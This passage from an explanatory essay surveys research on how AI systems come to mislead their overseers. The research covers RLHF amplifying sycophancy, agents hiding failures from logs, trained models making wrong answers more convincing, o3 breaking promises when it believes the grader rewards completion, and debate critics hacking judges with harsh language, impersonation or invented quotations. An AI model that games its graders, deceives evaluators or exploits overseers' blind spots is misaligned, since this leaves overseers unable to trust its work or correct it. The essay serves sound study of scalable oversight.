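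The rate could also have stayed flat for better reasons. AI may have written fewer faulty changes, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. He and colleagues found that developers more often had to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix, but they also followed it with new features more often, which suggests that they were busier in general. The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. Their data are good evidence that people checked less of the code, but don't show how many more faults got through.

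### Planting a fault to measure the reviewer

The company could answer that question by planting known faults in some pull requests and counting how many its reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment similarly slipped a dangerous command into a routine stream, as an attacker might, and took a victim-side measurement of how often ordinary people approved it.

The planted commands were much easier for testers to catch than an attacker's would be, since nobody had worded them to look harmless or timed them to catch people off guard. Testers refused about one dangerous command in six early in a session and about one in 20 after 50 prompts, so an agent that saved such commands for late in a session would get more of them approved. This would be true whether long sessions make people careless or careless people have longer sessions.

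## Does training find overseers' errors without intent?

An agent that deliberately saved its dangerous commands for late in a session would need to know something about people. Training can have a similar effect without that knowledge, because it also reinforces work that overseers overrate. If training has only selected outputs that raters liked, the AI will repeat the errors its raters rewarded, whereas an AI that has learned to work out what its overseer rewards can adapt to a new overseer without further training.

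### How approval amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what selection alone can do. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to say what pleases or agrees with a person at the cost of accuracy. They consider a user who holds a false belief, and a model that sometimes agrees with it and sometimes corrects it. RLHF raises the model's reward while limiting how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour. The ideal solution to that problem multiplies the original probability of each response by

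e^(βr),

where r is the response's reward and β is the optimisation pressure, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model originally agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and agreement earns one point more than correction because raters like it. The model will then agree 40% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 2 and 83% at β = 3. The calculation doesn't include a goal or any knowledge of people. But the result depends on how often the model originally agreed. A model that originally agreed 0.1% of the time would reach only 2% at β = 3. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create it, so the bias must come from the reward, and hence from the raters' preferences.

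They find that, in general, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates with e^(βr) among the original model's responses, meaning that it is overrepresented among the responses that earn high rewards.

### Lucky errors and deliberate gaming

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes them.

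Regressional Goodhart occurs because a score is imperfectly correlated with the quality it stands for. The highest-rated of many outputs is probably one that raters overrated. If quality and rating error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the amount by which the top output's rating exceeds the average is error. A second rating would expose many of these errors because they are due to chance.

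Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches unusual outputs for which the score no longer tracks quality. Suppose that every correction scores 1 point and agreement usually scores 0, but one agreeable answer in 100 is so persuasive that it scores 5. On average, raters prefer corrections. At β = 0.5, agreement falls from 20% to 14%, so the training seems to be working. At β = 2, agreement rises to 88%, and almost all the agreeable answers are the persuasive kind. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few rare, very highly rewarded responses can reverse the effect of training.

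Causal Goodhart occurs when training increases something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

In adversarial Goodhart, the AI manipulates the score. The same 2022 paper says it was unlikely to capture this effect because its models were too weak to do this, but that later systems might be able to.

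Of the four types of Goodhart effect, only adversarial Goodhart requires anything like an attacker. The regressional, extremal and causal types can occur even if the AI doesn't know it has an overseer. Repeated ratings reduce regressional errors, but extremal and causal errors can be systematic, in which case repetition doesn't remove them.

### An overseer who sees only part of the work

Overseers are especially likely to overrate work when they cannot see all of it. Suppose an agent installs software and the overseer sees only a log. The agent could follow either of two policies, meaning ways of behaving. The overseer counts every failure they cannot see as a success:

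| | Succeeds | Fails visibly | Hides a failure | True score | Overseer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Policy B | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Training on the overseer's scores prefers policy B, although it fails more often.

The example simplifies an analysis by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In one of their own examples, an agent installing graphics software can redirect its error messages away from the log. They split the overseer's error into overestimation and underestimation. E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages of each over everything a policy does. E⁺ is 0.35 for policy B and 0 for policy A.

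They use these errors to define two ways training can go wrong. Compared with some alternative, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher E⁺ and looks better to the overseer. It shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ but is truly worse, because it sacrifices real performance to make a good impression. Their main theorem, which assumes that the same events always produce the same log, concerns the truly best policy and the one that looks best to the overseer. If neither policy is best by the other's standard, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

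The reason takes only a few steps. Write J for a policy's true average score and J_obs for the average score the overseer would give it. The difference between them is the overseer's average error:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

The policy that training prefers has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J must be larger. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher, its E⁻ lower, or both.

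Lang and colleagues adopt a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Policy B is deceptive in this sense whatever the agent intends.

How much the overseer trusts a silent log can decide which policy training selects. Suppose every success leaves a confirmation in the log, while a hidden failure leaves nothing. If the overseer gives a silent log a score of s, policy B scores 0.60 + 0.35s and policy A still scores 0.70. Training selects B only if s is above about 0.29. Lang and colleagues found a threshold of this kind when they simulated their own example. The agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted, although the overseer was simulated too.

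Greater suspicion causes a different problem. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation is normally silent, so an overseer who distrusts silence pushes the agent to print long logs that the overseer would rather not read. They compare this overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

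A developer might try to correct for what the overseer cannot see. Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact description of the simulated overseer's beliefs, and it found the best policy in three of four cases where standard training had failed. They attribute one of the three to luck, since the feedback in that case was compatible with several goals. Real overseers' beliefs vary from person to person, and nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex system. Some information is also missing from the feedback. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, the developer cannot infer from the overseer's ratings how much they mind the suppression.

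### Do raters reward agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that human ratings favour sycophancy. It found that five AI assistants of the time were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. In existing human preference data, a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one. Wen and colleagues point out that the human studies used a model instructed to deceive. Those studies are therefore better evidence that people can fall for such answers than that ordinary training produces them.

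Later work has largely supported the link with training. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common in their experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 saved versions of open models from five families, from before post-training to release. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models, which had learned only to predict text, but present in every version that had gone through post-training.

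Human ratings may not be the only cause, because post-training also includes imitating example answers. If the behaviour was as rare in base models as Yao and colleagues report, the calculation above suggests that either the optimisation pressure was strong or the example answers introduced some of the behaviour first. Uncertainty doesn't seem to be the full explanation either, because most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones when the user's objection named an alternative answer.

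Most of this research measures models rather than people. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticised the field for not evaluating how people perceive the responses that researchers label sycophantic. Two projects from 2026 studied people directly. In a study from one of them, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 American adults discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without knowing which was which, and then chose one to continue with. The researchers predicted that people would choose the sycophantic AI more often than chance.

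That study concerns what people approve of, while *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tests whether sycophancy leads them away from the truth. Its 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot, whose feedback tended either to confirm their guesses or to challenge them. Confirming feedback was predicted to raise people's confidence more, even among those who never found the rule. If both predictions are right, people's choices would reward an AI for making them surer of their mistakes, and training on those choices would amplify the effect.

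### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes an AI's wrong answers harder for people to catch. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after training to 250 questions per task. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the story but only three minutes to judge the answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, which included running it on their own tests if they wished.

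For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. No large set of human judgements existed for the programs, so the researchers first watched how people checked them. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

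People approved more answers after training, but the models barely became more accurate:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

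Carelessness probably doesn't explain the evaluators' errors. They used the full three minutes on the stories before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more plausible evidence. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on the tests they wrote, and the programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

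Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute that the training was ordinary. They found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was never given the story. Neither model could learn to favour the truth, so the one being trained could gain little except by sounding right. When they reran the original setup, the model chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

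They then switched to a newer model that could fit the full story, also gave the story to the reward model, and let the newer model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They reran only the story task with the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, the experiment's code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

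Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that shortening text is common in popular training software. They said they withheld the story to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. They stand by their claim of unintended deception, but accept that intention is a spectrum and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

Both sides have a point. A reward model without access to the story is an extreme case of Lang and colleagues' overseer, and some human raters judge long documents they have not read. The experiment also shows that a model trained with such a reward model can mislead people who have the story but are in a hurry. But it is little evidence of how often RLHF produces this effect when the model and its judge have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an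 incentive to mislead, and add that products trained on their users' feedback have already misled people.

### When the user cannot check

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping assistant that had a table of three products' features, while its users could see only the prices. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the table. They compared small open models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

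Before training, one of these models claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where its table listed the feature as absent, and in 20.9% of cases where the table had no information about it. After training, the rates were 67.9% and 84.5%. If present, absent and unknown features are equally common, the table supported 73% of the model's positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. Yet more than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, far more than before.

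Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to answers on multiple-choice questions. Its claims became much less closely tied to those beliefs. The model had stopped reporting the truth more than it had lost track of it, which the researchers, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, describe as indifference to truth.

A habit of saying yes would produce much the same pattern without any plan to deceive, since saying yes pleased users whatever the facts were. The effect was also unusually large in the shopping task, where four kinds of misleading language became 27% to 58% more frequent after training, compared with 8% to 10% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios.

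The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

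The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. This is the company's own account of one incident with several simultaneous changes, so it cannot show how much the ratings contributed.

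It is more informative about why the company's checks failed. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The testers were a more independent check than the trial, which could not have corrected a bias in the thumbs-up ratings because it too depended on what users liked.

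### Do models come to represent the overseer?

All of these results could come from selection alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond selection to reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

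Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership want different things. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so any difference in behaviour between the copies indicates whose preferences the model follows. As a check, the researchers applied a version of the method to models they had trained to please a known authority, and in most tests it identified the right one.

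They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the work:

| Stage of training | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
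|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended on the grader's supposed preferences far more than the early version's did. A fixed habit of finishing tasks no matter what would not depend on those preferences.

The researchers also tested trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader during training, whether the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its behaviour changed much less when two of the others disagreed with each other, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to any authority they read about.

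Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from inside other models. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal signals that distinguished tasks by how easy they were to exploit. This distinction grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests that the model was using that representation.

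The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. Those documents also described an automated grader and spelled out its preferences, so the experiment shows that a model can act on what it was taught about its grader, but not that it can discover the weaknesses of a tired or hurried person. It also doesn't settle whether the model pursues reward as an end or as a means to something else.

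### What a study of overseers could have predicted

A researcher who had studied only people could have predicted the direction of many of these results. Raters' preference for agreement was visible in the data before anyone trained on it. Wen and colleagues saw that evaluators wrote only a few simple tests, so it was predictable that training would produce wrong programs that passed those tests. It was just as predictable that a shopping assistant would overstate what its users could not check.

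A study of raters is not enough to predict the size of the effect. It supplies the reward r in Shapira and colleagues' formula, but the outcome also depends on the original model's responses and the optimisation pressure β. The same one-point preference for agreement produced a sycophancy rate of 83% in one model and 2% in another. Even the predicted direction can be wrong if the study misses rare responses that raters find unusually persuasive. A researcher would have to look at what the AI produces under optimisation pressure to know which responses to show people.

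The o3 experiment goes further, because no overseer's judgement changed. The late version broke its promise either 87% or 9% of the time, depending only on what it believed about its grader, and measuring people could not have predicted that difference. Whether a model tracks its overseer also affects what happens when developers correct a bias. If the model has merely acquired a habit that the bias rewarded, retraining it on corrected ratings should weaken the habit, but a model that tracks its overseer could respond by looking for something else the overseer will accept.

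## Do judges fail because of the argument or their own beliefs?

The o3 experiment changed what a model believed about its grader. In debate experiments, researchers can instead put different arguers in front of the same judge or show the same argument to different judges. The attacker-side view better explains a drop in accuracy when only the arguer changes, while the victim-side view better explains a drop when only the judge changes.

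### Human debaters and hidden stories

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano (2020) reported OpenAI's early human debates, in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments. A debater using ambiguous language might claim that a sliding block "loses energy", meaning energy of motion, then switch to total energy, including heat, when challenged. An obfuscated argument might be a false proof with 100 steps and one mistake. An honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but have only a 1 in 100 chance of guessing which step is wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reports that natural attempts at recursive debate, which breaks an argument into smaller and smaller claims, can run into the same problem. Either tactic could defeat a careful judge who has no false beliefs about the subject.

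Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested one- and two-turn debates about long stories, with people as both debaters and judges. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Debate did help judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The debaters had read a story that the judge could not see, and they could show the judge verified quotations from it. The stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. They scored 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy, where only one person argued. Debate beat consultancy when skilled humans argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

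Michael and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes, some of which had several causes. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 25% of the mistakes in debate, the judge had stopped after one round, and an extra compulsory round might have prevented the mistake. In another 29%, the dishonest debater had played to the judge's false intuition. Those mistakes are hard to attribute to the judge or the debater alone, because the debater exploited an intuition the judge already had.

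### Same judge, stronger arguers

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden stories but used AI models as the arguers, so that their persuasiveness could be varied. The strongest arguers wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies.

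A consultancy judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. A more skilful consultant hides it better, but in a debate the opponent can quote it. Most of the wrong verdicts in debate happened because the debater with the correct answer had argued poorly, usually by choosing weak quotations. A judge can therefore fail because of the argument even when the dishonest side hasn't argued cleverly.

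In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker AI models as judges. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But on tasks where they could see everything the debaters saw, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone. Stronger debaters improved accuracy only modestly.

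Hiding the story makes the judge depend on the arguers for facts, so the quality of the argument has a large effect. A judge who already has all the facts depends more on their own reasoning. How much the argument seems to matter therefore depends partly on how the researchers designed the task.

### Why consultancy is a poor baseline

The accuracy of a consultancy judge depends on how often the consultant has to defend a wrong answer. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time if the consultant is wrong half the time, and 90% of the time if the consultant is wrong one time in ten, though the judge is equally gullible in both cases. Forcing a model to defend an answer it would not have given can also make consultancy look worse than it is, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

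Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a different measure, the agent score difference. It measures how far a method of oversight favours telling the truth over deceiving. In a simplified version, an arguer scores 1 if the judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a judge accepts an honest consultant's answer 90% of the time and a dishonest one's 34% of the time. The score difference is

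0.90 − 0.34 = 0.56.

If the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, this judge will be wrong 22% of the time, the same error rate Khan and colleagues found for people. In their debates, the honest side won 88% of the time and the dishonest side 12%, a difference of 76 percentage points. Honesty was an advantage in both methods, but a larger one in debate.

For the judge who believes everything, the difference is 0 no matter how often the consultant is wrong. An AI trained on this judge's verdicts would have no incentive to tell the truth, even if the judge happened to be right 90% of the time.

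### Debaters that train against a fixed judge

Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments from what existing models could already write. Training can go further because it changes the models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first study to show that training models to debate could make judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt had found no significant gain. Its debaters had to defend assigned answers. Two training studies from 2026 let the model choose its own answer, so they could also test whether debate improves those answers.

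In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) studied debates about competition mathematics. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic attacked it, and a smaller AI model, kept fixed throughout training, decided whether it was valid. The proposer's solutions improved during training. But in the four-turn version of the debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

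The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first, then denounced the solution in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. This judge hacking caused false alarms, whereas most of the failures described earlier were misses. A stronger judge slowed the judge hacking but did not prevent it.

The proposer could keep improving because training depends on differences in reward between solutions. If the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions but 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most good work, but a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. They plotted only one training run for each combination of protocol and judge, and they had spent more effort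 on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts.

Kenton and colleagues obtained a better result in a 2026 study with harder mathematics problems and more capable models. They compared debate with a baseline in which the judge saw only the solution. The judge was a fixed, weaker model that voted eight times on each solution. Repeated votes could not remove its systematic errors, and the baseline model found some of these errors. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline model's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

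With a critic present, the judge's verdicts stayed much closer to the truth. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. After the peak, the baseline's accuracy fell while debate's held steady. This matters more than the higher peak, because developers could not tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

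In preliminary runs, the critic hacked the judge here too. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

Another experiment used a weaker judge, a version of the same model that could not reason before answering and had to keep its reply under 50 words. The critic now invented quotations and falsely accused its opponent of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply restored much of the lost accuracy, although the proposer began writing in capital letters and making accusations. The judge therefore affected which dishonest tactics worked, and so which ones the critic learned.

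Researchers disagree about how much training the critic contributes. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found that improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. Kenton and colleagues found fixed critics no better than the baseline. Different methods may explain the conflict. Gould and colleagues generated many responses and kept the best, so they could find only behaviour that the original model already showed fairly often. Training can gradually reach behaviour that the original model would almost never produce.

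Another way to change the arguers is to let them cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a weak judge two models that disagreed about an expert-level question, with at least one model correct. When each model had to defend its own answer, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. When the models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers, the judge was right 62.1% of the time. Much of the gain probably comes from the models settling the question themselves, which leaves the judge little to decide. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest and accept that a dishonest model could defeat both this method and debate.

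### Does the judge check what the critic says?

Elasky and colleagues varied the arguers and the judge together, without training either. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the stronger model in each pair arguing and the weaker one judging. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weights recognising correct and incorrect answers equally. In those pairs, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, while its false alarms hardly changed. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs.

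Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once it had the critic's objections, which it merely summarised. The flight simulator students similarly looked less at their gauges when they had a computer aid.

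The two conditions always held or failed together, so five pairs cannot show which one matters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the same researchers add a set of mathematics problems and describe the result differently. They say debate helps once the judge's ability is above a threshold. The finding can therefore be evidence that the critic had too little to offer or that the judge was too weak to use it.

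### Same debates, different beliefs

To isolate the judge's contribution, researchers need to hold the arguments fixed. Rahman and colleagues (2025) did this with claims about COVID-19, comparing judges who held mainstream beliefs with judges who were sceptical of those beliefs. Both groups judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy, but the advantage was about 15 percentage points for judges with mainstream beliefs, which already pointed towards the right answer, and only about 5 for sceptics.

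In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) looked for topics on which people would hold weaker beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. For instance, someone who thinks reliable supersonic aircraft have never existed is likely to reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. About half the participants started with the correct general belief about their topic and half with the wrong one.

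The study collected 507 decisions from people. In the basic version, a participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and did not know what the participant believed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, although participants became more confident. Recchia and colleagues saw a similar rise in unwarranted confidence after people researched an AI's answer online.

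The gain from debate is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The basic debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, which left it more room to improve. Two other groups answered the question before and after reading a debate, and then discussed it. Reading the debate improved their scores from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change was significant after correcting for multiple tests. The average gain across the three groups is about 10 points. The basic debate group also finished only 9 points above the consultancy group. With roughly 90 people in the first group and 80 in the second, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

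After the debate, Carro and colleagues asked another group about a different statement on the same topic. Accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as in the basic version. This suggests that people had revised their general belief instead of just remembering which debater won, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

AI judges allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can give the same model different beliefs and show it the same debates. Carro and colleagues did this by writing either a correct or an incorrect belief into the judge's instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy changed as follows:

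| Belief given to the judge | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| Incorrect | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |

After the same debates, the two versions of the judge differed in accuracy by 85 percentage points. Debate made each version slightly more committed to what it already believed, perhaps because every debate argued both sides and so gave each judge something to agree with. A consultant presented only one side, which moved some judges with the wrong belief towards the truth but misled a larger number who had started out right.

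A real belief would probably have an effect smaller than 85 points. The judge was told to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind only for sufficiently strong reasons, so it may sometimes have kept its answer because it was following instructions. The effect of debate also varied by model. When the judge had an incorrect belief, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%.

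The results were just as mixed when the researchers gave the judges no belief. Debate improved GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges may already have known many of the facts, which would leave debate with little to add. Whatever the cause, studies that use AI judges may be a poor guide to how debate affects human judges.

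### Would a diverse jury be harder to fool?

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues tested parts of the proposal.

An example shows why even rare errors are dangerous in a recursive debate. Suppose a correct argument splits into five claims, each of those into five more, and each of those into five again. This gives 125 final claims, of which the judge will see only one. If the dishonest debater chooses which claims to challenge, it can win by finding a single final claim that the judge wrongly rejects. With a judge who errs on 2% of such claims, the chance that at least one is available is

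1 − 0.98¹²⁵ ≈ 92%.

If three people replace the judge, and each errs on 2% of claims but on unrelated ones, a majority will be wrong on only about 0.12% of claims. The chance that the debater can find such a claim then falls to about 14%. If all three err on the same claims, the chance stays at 92%. The jurors have to make different mistakes, and differences in age or nationality don't guarantee that they will.

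A jury is meant to make exploitable errors rarer. The protocol in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* instead assumes a limit on these errors and lets a debater overwrite the judge's answers up to that limit. Neither would necessarily stop tactics that work on everyone. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* mentions bribes and threats, which can work even if the debater couldn't carry them out, as long as the judge believes them.

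Carro and colleagues formed juries by combining the votes of people who had read a debate. Simple majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any group of people. Among everyone who had read a debate about the statement they were judging, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. However, a debater that had learned to make people confidently wrong could exploit this weighting.

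Most of the improvement came from reading the debate, and voting added only a few points. A small gain is roughly what to expect from small juries whose members are each not much better than chance. If three voters are each right 61% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 66% of the time. Discussing the debate did not measurably improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when people talked to one another and from 54.3% to 57.1% when a person talked to two AI models.

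In juries made up of AI judges, discussion could do harm. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with the correct belief and some with the incorrect one. Judges in the minority tended to give way to the majority, and they did so more often when they were right:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave up their answer | Wrong minority judges who adopted the correct answer |
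|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minority judges gave in more often than wrong ones, even though they had been more confident. Requiring the panel to reach consensus made matters worse. When two of the three judges had the correct belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% before the discussion to 81.9% after it.

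Diversity reversed the pattern, clearly with seven judges and less certainly with three. The diverse panels used several different models and gave each judge a different personal background, so the experiment cannot show which of these helped. The comparison used only AI judges, so it also does not show that people in a correct minority give way as the AI judges did. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve its final accuracy, whether or not the panel was diverse.

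None of this tests the worst case that Voudouris and colleagues consider, because the debaters defended statements the researchers had assigned. They could not search for a claim that a particular jury would misjudge.

### How much of the failure each side explains

The answer differs greatly depending on what the experiment varied. In the study by Khan and colleagues, changing the arguments by adding an opposing debater cut people's error rate almost in half, from 22% to 12%. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the debates stayed the same, and a change in the judge's belief moved accuracy by 85 points.

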